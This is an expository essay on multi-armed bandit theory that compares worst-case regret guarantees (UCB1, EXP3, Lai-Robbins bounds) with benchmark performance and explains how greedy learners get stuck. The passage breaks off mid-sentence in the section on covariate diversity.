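# Worst-case regret guarantees and measured performance as grounds for trusting learned decision policies

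## Regret, guarantees and benchmark scores

A learned decision policy is a rule for choosing actions that a computer system learns from data. Websites use such policies to pick articles and advertisements, online shops use them to set prices, and engineers use them to control robots and play games. Anyone deciding whether to rely on a policy can look for a proof that its losses stay small on every problem in a stated class, or for a record of good results on test problems and in live use.

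Test results and proofs have both shaped the field. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) traces Thompson sampling, now a standard learning rule, to a 1933 proposal for allocating patients in clinical trials. Academics largely ignored it for decades, until two articles reporting strong test results helped set off a surge of interest. Its main rival, the upper confidence bound (UCB) rule, came out of proofs. Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins published the theory in 1985, and *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer, 2002) reduced it to a short formula with a guarantee that holds after any number of rounds.

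### Choosing which article to show

When a visitor opens a news site, the site shows one headline from a pool and records whether the visitor clicks. That record doesn't show how the visitor would have responded to the other headlines. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, modelled the choice of stories for Yahoo's front page this way, with a reward of 1 for a click and 0 otherwise, so an article's average reward is its click-through rate.

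Researchers call this a bandit problem, after the gambler who faces a row of slot machines ("one-armed bandits") with unknown payouts. Each option is an arm, and each choice takes one round. The problem is hard because of missing feedback, which *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) illustrates by comparing three cases. An investor who buys one stock a day can still look up what every other stock did. A shop that makes a sale at one price learns that it would also have sold at any lower price. The news site learns nothing about the options it didn't choose.

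An ordinary machine-learning system learns from data that somebody has already collected. A system that learns from its own choices produces its own data, so it learns nothing about an arm it never plays. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) therefore describes collecting informative data and earning high reward as competing goals. These are usually called exploration (trying arms to find out about them) and exploitation (playing the arm that looks best).

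### Arms, instances and regret

A policy is a rule that maps what a system has observed to the action it takes. "Always show headline 3" is a policy, and so is "show headline 3 to readers under thirty and headline 5 to everyone else". The context is the information about a case that is available before the choice, such as the reader's age, and a bandit problem with such information is a contextual bandit. Context is useful because, as Li and colleagues point out, a male teenager is much more likely to want an article about iPods than one about retirement plans. A learner is a policy whose observations include the rewards of its own past choices, so its behaviour changes as the record grows.

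An instance is one problem, for example one set of arms with fixed average rewards. The learner does not know which instance it faces. An arm's gap in an instance is the best arm's average reward minus its own.

Regret is the reward that a learner loses over a run compared with a stated standard, usually that of playing the best arm in every round. Write μ_best for the best arm's mean reward and μ(a_t) for the mean reward of the arm played in round t. After T rounds the regret is

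R(T) = T × μ_best − [μ(a_1) + μ(a_2) + … + μ(a_T)]

As a running example, a learner chooses between two arms for 10,000 rounds. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6 and the other with probability 0.5, and otherwise the reward is 0. Always playing the better arm earns 6,000 on average and always playing the worse one earns 5,000, so the most regret possible is 1,000. Choosing by a fair coin toss in every round gives a regret of about 500. Each play of the worse arm adds 0.1, the gap between the arms' average rewards, so regret is the number of those plays divided by ten. In general, regret is the sum over all arms of each arm's gap from the best arm times the number of times the learner played it.

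In the example, the worse arm will still have the higher total about 7% of the time after 100 plays of each.

The formula uses mean rewards because, as Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, this removes the noise and keeps regret from going negative. Someone who plays the worse arm 10,000 times and gets lucky might collect 5,080, but the regret is still 1,000. People running real websites don't know the means, so they can't compute regret directly. It is useful in proofs and in simulations where the experimenter sets the means.

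Regret also depends on what a policy is compared with. Suppose the running example has two equally common types of reader. Headline A gets clicks from 90% of the first type and 30% of the second, which averages to 0.6. Headline B gets 20% and 80%, which averages to 0.5. Showing A to everyone has zero regret against the best single arm. A policy that matches headline to reader earns 0.85 per round, so compared with that policy, showing A to everyone loses 0.25 per round, or 2,500 over the run. For this reason, according to *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012), work on contextual bandits measures regret against the best policy in a chosen set rather than the best arm. If every policy in that set is poor, a learned policy can have low regret and still perform poorly.

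### Linear and sublinear regret

Theorists mostly care about how regret grows with T. Linear regret grows in proportion to T, so the learner keeps losing the same amount per round. Sublinear regret grows more slowly, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. A learner is called no-regret if its regret is proven to be sublinear on every instance of a stated class, although its total regret usually keeps rising. The table compares four growth rates, with a loss of 0.1 per round for the linear case and every other constant set to 1.

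| Growth of regret | Total after 10,000 rounds | Loss per round | Total after 1,000,000 rounds | Loss per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, 0.1 × T | 1,000 | 0.1 | 100,000 | 0.1 |
| T to the power 2/3 | 464 | 0.046 | 10,000 | 0.01 |
| Square root of T | 100 | 0.01 | 1,000 | 0.001 |
| Natural logarithm of T | 9 | 0.0009 | 14 | 0.00001 |

*Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a textbook, notes that many applications can tolerate linear regret. A policy that loses an average of 0.0001 clicks per visitor loses one click over 10,000 visitors. The growth rate describes regret in the long run, and the constant factor determines how many rounds pass before that growth rate matters.

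### Four basic learners

Greedy plays the arm with the highest average reward so far and never explores on purpose. It can keep playing a poor arm indefinitely if that arm gives a few lucky early rewards.

Epsilon-greedy does the same on most rounds, but with a small probability ε it picks an arm at random. If ε stays constant, the learner keeps exploring long after it has learned everything useful, and its regret grows linearly. With ε at 0.1, the random picks alone add at least 50 to the regret in the running example, and another 50 for every further 10,000 rounds.

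UCB adds a bonus to each arm's average and plays the arm with the highest sum. In UCB1, the version that Auer and colleagues introduced, the bonus is the square root of (2 ln t)/n, where t is the number of rounds so far and n is the number of times the learner has played that arm. An arm with few plays gets a large bonus, so UCB picks arms that have either a high average or few plays.

Thompson sampling keeps a probability distribution over each arm's mean reward, draws one value from each distribution, and plays the arm with the highest draw. When rewards are 0 or 1, the algorithm only has to count each arm's successes and failures.

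An example from Russo and colleagues shows how the four differ. A learner has played arm 1 a thousand times with 600 successes, arm 2 a thousand times with 400 successes, and arm 3 five times with two. Greedy plays arm 1. Epsilon-greedy mostly does too, but its random picks fall on arm 2 as often as on arm 3, although arm 2 has almost no chance of being the best. UCB1 plays arm 3, because that arm's bonus is about 1.74, compared with 0.12 for each of the others. Thompson sampling plays each arm with the probability that it is the best given the record, which is 0.82 for arm 1, 0.18 for arm 3 and practically zero for arm 2.

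### The form of a guarantee

A regret bound, or guarantee, always has the same shape:

For every instance in class C, under assumptions A, the expected regret after T rounds is at most f(T).

For UCB1, the class C contains every problem with two or more arms whose rewards lie between 0 and 1. The main assumption is that each arm's mean reward stays the same whatever has happened before. Auer and colleagues note that the arms need not be independent of one another. The function f grows with the logarithm of T.

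The guarantee is strong because it holds for every instance. *A Behavioral Model for Exploration vs. Exploitation* (2022) defines worst-case regret as the maximum regret over all instances, and a guarantee bounds that maximum, so nobody needs to know which instance they face or how likely it was. But the guarantee limits only expected regret, which averages over randomness in the rewards and any random choices by the learner, so the regret of a single run can exceed the bound f(T).

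The function f may depend on the gaps. If it does, each instance has its own bound, and for UCB1 that bound grows without limit as a gap shrinks towards zero. But a smaller gap also means that each wrong choice loses less. With two arms and a gap of 0.001, a learner that plays the wrong arm in all 10,000 rounds loses only 10. Chen and colleagues therefore also give a worst-case bound for UCB that does not depend on the gaps, so a single figure covers the whole class for a given number of arms and rounds.

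Slivkins cautions that a bound over a class of problems reflects the worst case in that class. The bound is too pessimistic if the bad instances almost never occur, and too optimistic if the class rests on a strong assumption that does not quite hold. The second error is more dangerous because the theorem is still true but does not apply to the problem at hand.

### What a benchmark score measures

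A benchmark score is an average over problems that somebody chose. The classic small example is the ten-armed testbed in Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, which MathWorks' *10- Armed Bandit Test bed using greedy algorithm* (2018) describes. The testbed has 2,000 randomly generated problems with ten arms each. The arms' means come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, the rewards have variance 1 around those means, and each run lasts 1,000 rounds. The score is a learner's average result over the 2,000 runs.

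An average can hide a failure that a guarantee would rule out. Suppose a benchmark has 100 problems, each with two arms, a gap of 0.1 between their mean rewards, and 10,000 rounds. Learner X has a regret of 20 on 99 problems and the maximum of 1,000 on the last. Learner Y has a regret of 40 on every problem. X scores better on the benchmark, with an average regret of about 30, but only Y satisfies a worst-case bound of 40 across the 100 problems. Which learner is better depends on whether the last problem matters and how often it occurs in practice.

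In one paper, Auer and colleagues proved regret bounds and then ran tests on seven problems they had chosen, three with two arms and four with ten, averaging 100 runs of 100,000 plays each. One of the problems they labelled hard had arms with mean rewards of 0.55 and 0.45, close to the running example. They also tested UCB1-TUNED, a variant of UCB1 whose bonus accounts for how much an arm's rewards vary. It did substantially better than UCB1 in essentially all the experiments, but they could not prove a regret bound for it.

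A version of epsilon-greedy in which ε shrinks over time got most of the best scores. But Auer and colleagues had tuned it separately on each problem and given it the true gap between the best and second-best arms, details that headline scores seldom include. With poor tuning, its performance dropped quickly. A website operator can't look up the gap, so the scores partly reflect information the learner would lack in use.

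Still, a better regret bound does not guarantee better performance on ordinary problems. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* notes that algorithms whose regret grows as T to the power 2/3 are worse in theory than those with square-root growth, but often perform well in practice because average cases differ from worst cases.

Guarantees differ from benchmarks in two ways. They are proved rather than measured, and they cover the worst case rather than an average. These differences do not have to go together. Theorists also prove bounds on Bayesian regret, which is regret averaged over a known probability distribution of instances. A policy with such a bound can still perform terribly on a rare instance, as the benchmark winner X can.

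### Learning in use and frozen policies

All of the bounds above concern learners that keep learning while in use. Many systems instead use a policy that developers train, often in a simulator, and then fix before deployment, so the rewards it earns in use cannot change its later choices. UCB1's formula is also fixed, but UCB1 is still learning because its averages and bonuses change as it runs, and these determine its choices.

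If a frozen policy loses e per round on average compared with the best policy, its regret after T rounds is e times T, which is linear however small e is. A no-regret claim therefore cannot cover a frozen policy unless the policy is already optimal, even if the training algorithm was a no-regret learner.

Suppose a learner goes through the 10,000 rounds of the running example with a regret of 100, meaning that it played the worse arm 1,000 times. Its average loss is 0.01 per round. If an engineer picks one of those rounds at random and freezes the choice made in it, there is a one in ten chance of freezing the worse arm, which adds 1,000 to the regret in every later stretch of 10,000 rounds because nothing in the system corrects it. Otherwise the better arm is frozen and there is no further loss. With only two arms, the engineer would sensibly freeze the one the learner played most often,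 but policies for long sequences of decisions rarely allow such a simple majority vote.

Theory can bound e, the shortfall per episode, for a frozen policy. Chen and colleagues get such a bound from a no-regret run by drawing one policy at random from those the learner used in successive episodes (complete attempts at the task) and keeping it. With probability at least 1 − δ, its shortfall per episode is at most the bound on the run's average regret divided by δ. If the regret bound grows as the square root of the number of episodes, halving this bound on the shortfall takes four times as much training. More training brings the bound closer to zero but never all the way, and any remaining shortfall accumulates for as long as the policy stays in use.

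## How a regret bound is proved and what it promises

The regret bound for UCB1 has a short proof, which shows where the constants in the bound come from. The proofs of most later bounds for learners of this kind follow the same steps.

### The proof for UCB1

Regret in the running example is 0.1 times the number of plays of the worse arm, so Auer and colleagues only had to bound that number. UCB1 plays each arm once, then repeatedly picks the arm with the highest index, which is the arm's average reward plus its bonus of √(2 ln t / n).

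The average of a few random rewards can land far from the true mean, and the Chernoff-Hoeffding inequality limits how often this happens. Take n rewards that lie between 0 and 1 and have a constant mean. The chance that their average exceeds the mean by ε or more is at most

e^(−2nε²)

and the same limit applies to falling short by ε. After 100 plays, the chance that an average is 0.1 too high is at most 14%. After 1,000 plays it is about two in a billion.

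Setting ε equal to the bonus cancels the n, so the chance of an error as large as the bonus is at most 1/t⁴. The bonus is chosen so that this bound doesn't depend on how many times the learner has played the arm. At round 100, the bound is one in a hundred million whether the learner has played the arm five times or ninety.

Suppose UCB1 picks the worse arm in round t. That arm's index must then be at least as high as the better arm's, which can only happen if at least one of these holds:

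- the better arm's average is below its mean by at least its bonus;
- the worse arm's average is above its mean by at least its bonus;
- the worse arm's bonus is more than half the gap.

In the running example, if each arm's average is within its bonus of its mean, the better arm's index is above 0.6 and the worse arm's index is below 0.5 plus twice its bonus. Once the worse arm's bonus has shrunk to 0.05, the algorithm can't choose that arm.

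The bonus shrinks to half the gap after 8 ln t / gap² plays, which at round 10,000 means 7,369 plays. Any play of the worse arm beyond this cap requires an average that is wrong by a whole bonus. Auer and colleagues don't know how often the learner has played each arm by round t, so they add up the error chances for every possible pair of counts. There are at most t² pairs, each with a chance of at most 2/t⁴, which makes 2/t² for the round. Adding this up over all rounds, however many there are, gives at most π²/3, or about 3.3 extra plays. One more play covers rounding the cap up to a whole number. Multiplying the plays by the gap gives

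expected regret ≤ 8 ln T / gap + (1 + π²/3) × gap

With more than two arms, the bound is the sum of this expression over all arms that are not the best. In the running example, ln T is 9.21, so the main term is 736.8 and the smaller term is 0.4. The bound is therefore about 737, and the most regret possible is 1,000.

Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Why Most Optimism Bandit Algorithms Have the Same Regret Analysis*, finds the same structure in the proofs for several relatives of UCB1, including an algorithm for rewards that depend linearly on known features of the arms. Each proof needs one inequality showing that the estimates are close to the truth, followed by two short steps that involve no probability. Proof-checking software has also confirmed regret bounds for UCB, both in Isabelle (Faber, 2025, *Discrete Upper Confidence Bound Algorithm in HOL*) and in Lean (Degenne and Rauber, *Bandit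 algorithms in Lean*).

### The Lai-Robbins lower bound and the factor of sixteen

Choosing by coin toss in every round gives a regret of 500 on the running example, so UCB1's guarantee of 737 looks weak. Either UCB1 incurs more regret than necessary or the proof is loose, and a lower bound helps to tell which.

Lai and Robbins showed in 1985 how many plays of a worse arm are unavoidable in the long run. Their result uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence D, which measures how fast evidence builds up that two reward distributions differ. For rewards of 0 or 1, with mean p for the worse arm and q for the best arm,

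D = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

With p = 0.5 and q = 0.6, D is 0.0204. If an arm's true mean is 0.6, the chance that its record after n plays looks like that of an arm with mean 0.5 is roughly e^(−nD). A learner that gives up on such an arm by mistake loses reward in every remaining round, so it has to reduce that chance to about 1/T. This takes n = ln T / D plays, or 451 here, which adds 4.9 ln T, or about 45, to the regret.

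The theorem covers only learners whose number of plays of worse arms grows more slowly than any positive power of T on every instance. Without this condition the theorem would be false, because always playing arm 1 gives zero regret on every instance where arm 1 is best.

UCB1's bound is about sixteen times higher than 45. For each unit of ln T, Auer and colleagues allow 8/gap² plays of the worse arm, which is 800 here. Lai and Robbins require 1/D, which is 49 and is never more than 1/(2 × gap²). The factor of sixteen is the product of two factors of four:

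- **The bonus is twice as wide as it needs to be.** A bonus of √(ln t / (2n)) would match the Lai-Robbins requirement. Halving the size of a bonus takes four times as many plays, so UCB1 really does explore more than necessary.
- **The proof waits until the bonus is half the gap.** It has to allow for a worse arm whose average is too high by a full bonus. In a typical run the average is close to the mean by then, and the arm stops winning when its bonus is about as large as the gap, after a quarter as many plays.

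Later proofs removed most of this slack. According to *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, in 2011 Aurélien Garivier and Olivier Cappé combined a tighter way of adding up the error probabilities with a finer set of conditions. For a bonus as wide as UCB1's, their result lowers the main term to 2 ln T / gap, or 184 in the running example. As the bonus narrows toward the smallest width their proof covers, the main term approaches ln T / (2 × gap), which the Lai-Robbins result shows nobody can improve. Auer and colleagues had already proposed a more complicated learner, UCB2, whose main term can approach the same value, but the other constant in its bound grows without limit as it does so. For normally distributed rewards, *On Lai's Upper Confidence Bound in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) gives bounds for finite T with the best possible leading constant.

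The actual regret of UCB1 is lower still. Han, Khamaru and Zhang (2024), in *UCB algorithms for multi-armed bandits*, derived a formula for it from the observation that UCB1 keeps the indexes of all arms nearly equal. By the end of the running example, the worse arm has had about 877 plays and has a bonus of 0.145, and the better arm has had 9,123 plays and has a bonus of 0.045. Both indexes are then 0.645, and the regret is about 88. Han and colleagues proved the formula for normally distributed noise, and it closely matched their simulations of two-armed problems with 3,000 rounds. So most of the gap between the bound of 737 and the Lai-Robbins figure of 45 comes from the proof, although UCB1's regret is still about twice the Lai-Robbins figure.

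### Bounds that do not depend on the gap

Regret also can't exceed the gap times T, and combining this limit with 8 ln T / gap gives UCB1 a bound that does not depend on the gap. As the gap grows, the first limit rises and the second falls. With two arms and 10,000 rounds, both equal about 858 at a gap of 0.086, so UCB1's regret stays below roughly 858 whatever the gap. For two arms the bound is √(8T ln T), and with K arms it grows as √(KT ln T). Chen and colleagues note that the bound that depends on the gap is often tighter.

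No learner can do much better than this in the worst case. In *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2002) proved that for any learner, any number of arms K and any T of at least K, there is an instance on which the learner's expected regret is at least √(KT)/20, or about 7 in the running example. The hard instances have gaps of about 1/√T. Telling two arms apart takes roughly 1/gap² plays, so a gap of 0.01 takes all 10,000 plays in the run. The learner therefore plays the wrong arm in a large share of the rounds, and its regret is proportional to the gap times T, which is √T.

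The √T worst-case lower bound is compatible with the Lai-Robbins result, under which regret can grow as slowly as ln T. *Bandit theory part I* (2016) gives a lower bound of ln T / gap for a fixed gap and √T for the worst gap. Lai and Robbins fix the instance and then let T grow, so any gap eventually becomes easy to detect, while the worst-case result fixes T first and then picks the hardest instance for that T.

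For two arms with rewards of 0 or 1, the constant is known fairly precisely. *Two-Armed Bandit Problem, Data Processing, and Parallel Version of the Mirror Descent* (Kolnogorov, Nazin and Shiyan, 2017) cites a theorem by Walter Vogel that for large T the best achievable worst-case regret lies between 0.612 and 0.752 times √(T/4), or between 31 and 38 for 10,000 rounds. The upper figure comes from a simple rule that alternates between the arms until their total rewards differ by 0.584 × √(T/4), which is 29 here, and then plays the leader for the remaining rounds. Its regret is highest when the arms' mean rewards differ by about 0.019.

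So this rule's regret is at most about 38 on any instance, although the Lai-Robbins figure for the running example is 45. The two are consistent because the Lai-Robbins result does not bound regret at any particular finite T. Each pair of alternating plays adds one gap of regret and on average moves the totals one gap further apart, so if the gap is easy to detect, the rule's regret is about equal to its threshold. The threshold grows with √T, and at T = 1,000,000 it is 292, while the Lai-Robbins figure is 68.

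Han and colleagues proved a matching lower bound for UCB1, so a better proof could not remove the extra factor of √(ln T) from its worst-case regret. A variant called MOSS, whose bonus drops to zero once an arm has been played T/K times, avoids the factor.

### EXP3 and rewards that are not random

UCB1's proof fails if an arm's mean can drift. *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem* gives the example of a sender who repeatedly chooses a route for data through a network, where the cost of each route may follow no fixed distribution. Suppose instead that the rewards for every arm in every round are arbitrary numbers between 0 and 1, fixed in advance. Regret is then the highest total reward of any single arm minus the learner's expected total.

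UCB1 has no useful guarantee when an adversary sets the rewards. Its past choices and rewards determine its next choice, so an adversary who knows the rule can set the reward to 0 for the arm UCB1 is about to pick and to 1 for the other arm. Over 10,000 rounds, UCB1 earns nothing, although always picking the better of the two arms would earn at least 5,000.

The EXP3 algorithm avoids this by choosing at random. Each of the K arms starts with a weight of 1. In each round, EXP3 spreads a small share γ of the probability evenly over all arms, so that it keeps trying each of them, and divides the rest in proportion to the weights. If it draws an arm that had probability p and receives the reward x, it multiplies that arm's weight by e^(γx/(pK)). Dividing by p corrects for the rounds in which EXP3 doesn't see the arm's reward. If it draws an arm one time in ten, it counts the reward tenfold, which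 makes the estimate right on average.

The proof follows the sum of all the weights. At the end of the run the sum is at least as large as the weight of the best arm, which grows exponentially with that arm's estimated total reward. In each round, though, the sum can only grow by a factor that depends on what EXP3 has just earned, apart from a small correction. A high total for the best arm therefore forces a high total for EXP3. Working this out gives

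expected regret ≤ 1.72 × γ × G + K ln K / γ

where G is the best arm's total reward. A larger γ means more wasted exploration and a smaller one means slower learning. G is at most T, so the best choice for the running example is a γ of about 0.009, which makes each term about 154. The general bound is 2.63 × √(TK ln K), or about 310 here.

EXP3's bound of 310 holds for every gap and is less than half of UCB1's 737, even though EXP3 assumes much less. But 310 is still loose, because according to *A PDE-Based Analysis of the Symmetric Two-Armed Bernoulli Bandit* (2022), the best proved bound for two arms that holds at every T is about 1.665 × √T, or 167. That bound is for information-directed sampling, a rule that weighs the expected regret of a choice against the information it would provide.

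### The price of a lower bound on one arm

All the worst-case bounds so far treat the arms alike. A company trying out new strategies might prefer a learner with especially low regret in case its existing strategy turns out to be the best. Lattimore (2015), in *The Pareto Regret Frontier for Bandits*, worked out how much favouring one arm must weaken the guarantee for another. For each arm, take the largest regret over all instances in which that arm is the best. If this is B for the favoured arm, it must be at least of order KT/B for some other arm.

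The reason is again that the learner gets no feedback from an arm it doesn't play. Suppose there are two arms, an existing strategy and a new one, and the learner's regret must stay below B whenever the existing strategy is best. If the new strategy is worse by g, the learner can play it at most B/g times. But it needs about 1/g² plays to notice that the new strategy is better by g. When g is below 1/B, 1/g² is more than B/g, so the learner sticks with the existing strategy even if the new one is better, and loses up to T/B over T rounds.

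Leaving constants aside, a learner that treats an existing strategy and a new one alike over 10,000 rounds can hold its regret to about 100, whichever is better. If it holds regret to 10 when the existing strategy is better, it risks regret of 1,000 when the new one is. If the bound for the existing strategy is a constant B that doesn't grow with the number of rounds T, the regret when the new strategy is better grows linearly with T. With ten arms, treating them all alike gives a bound of about 300 for each, and lowering the bound for one arm to 100 raises it to at least 900 for another.

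Lattimore calls the result elegant but disappointing, because the trade-off is much milder for a learner that can see the rewards of every option, as an investor can. Such a learner can have constant regret against one option with only a small increase in regret against the others.

Other kinds of preference involve similar trade-offs. *Causal Bandits* (2024) studies problems in which the learner also observes extra information related to the reward. Its frontier has the same form, in that the product of the regret bound for a class of easy instances and the bound for all instances must be about KT, up to logarithmic factors. Wang, Ye and Zhong (2026), in *Toward the Optimal Regret–Instability Trade-off in Multi-Armed Bandits*, showed that lower worst-case regret also makes how often each arm is played vary more from run to run.

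### Reading a bound

Suppose a website must choose between two headlines whose click rates are unknown but constant. The gap-free bound for UCB1 guarantees that the site's average loss per visitor will be at most 0.01 after about 1.1 million visitors, whatever the two rates are. If the site knew that the rates differ by 0.1, about 91,000 visitors would be enough. No set of test problems can support such a guarantee, because the next pair of headlines may be unlike any in the set.

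The same bound is a poor forecast of how much the site will actually lose. Besides the drop from 737 to 88 for UCB1, Kolnogorov and colleagues report a gap for a relative of EXP3 with two arms. The proved worst-case constant was 4.71, but in simulations with 10,000 runs per setting it was about 2.0. Over 10,000 rounds, that means a worst-case regret of about 100 instead of 236. The constants in Lattimore's theorem are even looser. Its upper bound includes a factor of 252, so with two arms and 10,000 rounds, the guarantee for the neglected arm in the example above would be 252,000, although a run of that length can lose at most 10,000.

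Bounds are also unreliable for ranking two learners. The table gives figures for the running example and for a longer run with the same two arms.

| | 10,000 rounds | 1,000,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Largest possible regret | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Coin toss in every round | 500 | 50,000 |
| UCB1, proved bound | 737 | 1,106 |
| EXP3, proved bound | 310 | 3,097 |
| UCB1, estimated regret | 88 | 249 |
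| Alternate, then play the leader, estimated regret | 29 | 292 |
| Lai-Robbins figure | 45 | 68 |

EXP3's proved regret bound is smaller than UCB1's up to around 86,000 rounds and larger after that. But a bound is only an upper limit on regret, so the policy with the smaller bound may not have the smaller regret. The order of the policies' true regrets can also depend on the number of rounds, T. In the estimates, the alternating rule has a third of UCB1's regret over 10,000 rounds but more regret than UCB1 over a million.

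Sometimes the ranking of algorithms that theory predicts appears only after more rounds than most systems will ever run. MOSS has a better worst-case bound than UCB, but on some instances with unequal gaps its regret grows with a larger constant. In an example Lattimore built to show this, the problem became significant only with 1,000 arms and a billion rounds. MOSS compared well with UCB in all his other experiments.

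## How learners without a guarantee get stuck

UCB1's bound is loose, but it rules out a kind of failure that the greedy algorithm is prone to. Many real decision systems are greedy because trying an option that looks worse costs money or seems unfair to the person who receives it. *A Smoothed Analysis of the Greedy Algorithm for the Linear Contextual Bandit* (Kannan, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of lenders, who see whether their borrowers repay but never learn whether rejected applicants would have repaid. The greedy algorithm also does well in many tests, and some language models behave much like it when they make repeated choices.

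### Greedy on the running example

Suppose greedy starts by trying each arm once. The better arm returns 0 with probability 0.4 and the worse arm returns 1 with probability 0.5, so both happen in 20% of runs. In those runs, the better arm's average is 0, while the worse arm's average stays above 0 however many failures follow, because it includes the first success. Greedy therefore plays the worse arm in every remaining round, and its regret is close to the maximum of 1,000.

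Since one run in five ends this way, greedy's expected regret is at least about 200 over 10,000 rounds. It grows by at least 0.02 with each further round, so it is linear.

Greedy can also get stuck when both arms return 0, which happens in another 20% of runs. If it breaks ties at random, it then keeps whichever arm succeeds first, and this is the worse arm in 5 out of 11 such runs. That raises the lower bound on expected regret to about 290. In the 30% of runs where both arms return 1, greedy may settle on either arm, so the true figure lies between about 290 and 590. Choosing by coin toss in every round loses about 500 in every run, whereas greedy usually loses either very little or nearly the maximum possible.

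UCB1's bound, 80 × ln T + 0.4, does not show that UCB1 is the better choice here until about round 43,000, when it falls below greedy's minimum loss of 0.02 × T. Counting the runs that start with two 0s brings this forward to about round 28,000. UCB1 actually overtakes greedy much sooner. By the formula of Han and colleagues, UCB1 loses about 39 in its first 2,000 rounds, while greedy loses at least 40.

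*The Greedy Advantage in Finite-Horizon Bandits* (2026) splits greedy's regret into a transient part, which the learner incurs before it settles on an arm, and a linear part, which it incurs by settling on the wrong one. The transient part does not depend on T, while UCB1's regret keeps growing with ln T because UCB1 never stops sampling the other arms. Greedy can therefore have lower regret in short runs and on problems where it rarely gets stuck.

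More trials at the start make the trap rarer but do not remove it. With five trials of each arm, there is about a 1% chance that the better arm returns only 0s while the worse arm returns at least one 1, and regret still grows by at least 0.001 per round. *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?* (2026) proves that for any fixed number of exploration rounds, a learner that is greedy afterwards has linear regret on some instance with rewards of 0 or 1. Exploration has to grow with the length of the run, as it does in the rule that alternates between two arms until one leads by a multiple of √T.

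### Decoys

So far the learner has had no information about how the arms are related, but often some is available. For example, a shop can assume that two similar prices will bring in similar revenue, so a sale at one price is evidence about the other. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) works out exactly when such information keeps greedy from getting stuck. The learner is given a finite list of reward functions that includes the true one, and each function assigns a mean reward to every arm. In each round, greedy picks the function with the smallest squared error on the rewards so far and plays that function's best arm.

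Suppose the learner in the running example knows that the two means add up to 1.1. After the unlucky start, greedy plays the worse arm, and that arm's average drifts down towards 0.5. A mean of 0.5 for this arm implies 0.6 for the other, so greedy switches.

Slivkins and colleagues call an instance self-identifiable if, for every arm except the best, someone who knew only the list of functions and that arm's exact mean could conclude that the arm is not the best. An instance that isn't self-identifiable has a decoy, which is another function on the list that gives some inferior arm its true mean but makes that arm the best. Without the known sum, a function with means of 0.4 and 0.5 is a decoy for the running example. It gives the worse arm its true mean, so a learner that plays only that arm never sees evidence against the decoy.

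Their main theorem has two halves, both for normally distributed rewards with a variance of 1. If the instance is self-identifiable, greedy satisfies

expected regret after t rounds ≤ T₀ + (K/Γ)² × O(ln t)

whatever data it starts with. Here T₀ is the number of warm-up rounds, K is the number of arms, and Γ is the smallest non-zero difference, on any arm, between the true function and another function on the list. If the instance has a decoy and the warm-up is one trial per arm, then with some positive probability greedy plays the decoy's arm in every later round. Its expected regret is therefore linear.

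The proof for self-identifiable instances limits how often greedy plays an inferior arm. After about K/Γ² plays, ignoring logarithms, the arm's average is almost certainly within Γ/2 of its true mean. A function that gives the arm a different mean misses that average by at least Γ/2. Over that many plays, these misses total more than the error of the true function, which stays around K. So the function that greedy selects must have the right mean for this arm. Because the instance is self-identifiable, the arm can't be that function's best arm, so greedy doesn't play it.

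The proof for decoys relies on two chance events. The single trial of every other arm must give a reward close to what the decoy predicts, and the average reward of the decoy's arm must stay close to its true mean from then on. While both hold, the decoy fits the data better than any other function. The events are independent because they concern different arms, and each has a positive probability, so there is a positive probability that both occur.

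That probability may be tiny, because the theorem only guarantees that it is at least e^(−cK/Γ_dec²) for some constant c, where Γ_dec is the smallest non-zero difference, on any arm, between the decoy and another function on the list. With two arms and a Γ_dec of 0.1, K/Γ_dec² is 200, so unless c is very small, this minimum is far below the 20% calculated directly for the running example. Slivkins and colleagues acknowledge that the constants can be poor in both halves of their result. The result shows whether regret is linear or sublinear, but not how many rounds pass before the difference matters.

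Decoys are common. In a linear bandit, each arm is a list of numbers, and its mean reward is the sum of those numbers, each multiplied by an unknown weight. Suppose the weights are 0.6 and 0.2. Arm (1, 1) is the best and earns 0.8, while arm (1, −1) earns 0.4. If the weights were 0.2 and −0.2, arm (1, −1) would still earn 0.4 but would be the best arm. A learner that keeps playing (1, −1) learns only that the first weight is 0.4 larger than the second, which is true in both cases. Slivkins and colleagues use this construction to show that almost all instances of linear bandits have a decoy.

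The same holds for Lipschitz bandits, in which the rewards of two arms can't differ by more than the distance between the arms. For any arm that has a positive mean but isn't the best, a function that peaks at that arm and falls in every direction as fast as this limit allows is a decoy. A greedy shop can therefore still get stuck even if it knows that similar prices bring similar revenue, because what it learns about prices near its own doesn't determine the revenue at prices further away.

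Greedy succeeds only on problems that are easy for every algorithm that stops playing an arm once the data have determined the arm's mean and shown that the arm is inferior. Slivkins and colleagues prove that every such algorithm has sublinear regret on self-identifiable instances. The condition is modest, so greedy's success mostly reflects how easy the problem is.

### How diverse contexts do the exploring

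Greedy does better when the cases vary. Suppose a site has two equally common types of reader, coded as X = 1 and X = −1, and the mean reward of arm i is X times an unknown number β_i. Greedy estimates β_1 and β_2. If its estimate of β_1 is higher, it shows arm 1 to readers with X = 1 and arm 2 to the rest. If its estimate of β_2 is higher, it does the reverse. Either way, each arm gets about half of the readers, so both estimates converge on the true values even if they start out wrong.

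Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017), in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, turned this idea into a condition called covariate diversity. Contexts are now vectors, and each arm has its own vector of weights. With two arms, greedy's current estimates divide the contexts with a plane through the origin, and each arm gets the contexts on one side. Covariate diversity requires that wherever the plane falls, the contexts on each side still vary in every direction. Formally, there must be a λ₀ > 0 such that for every vector u,

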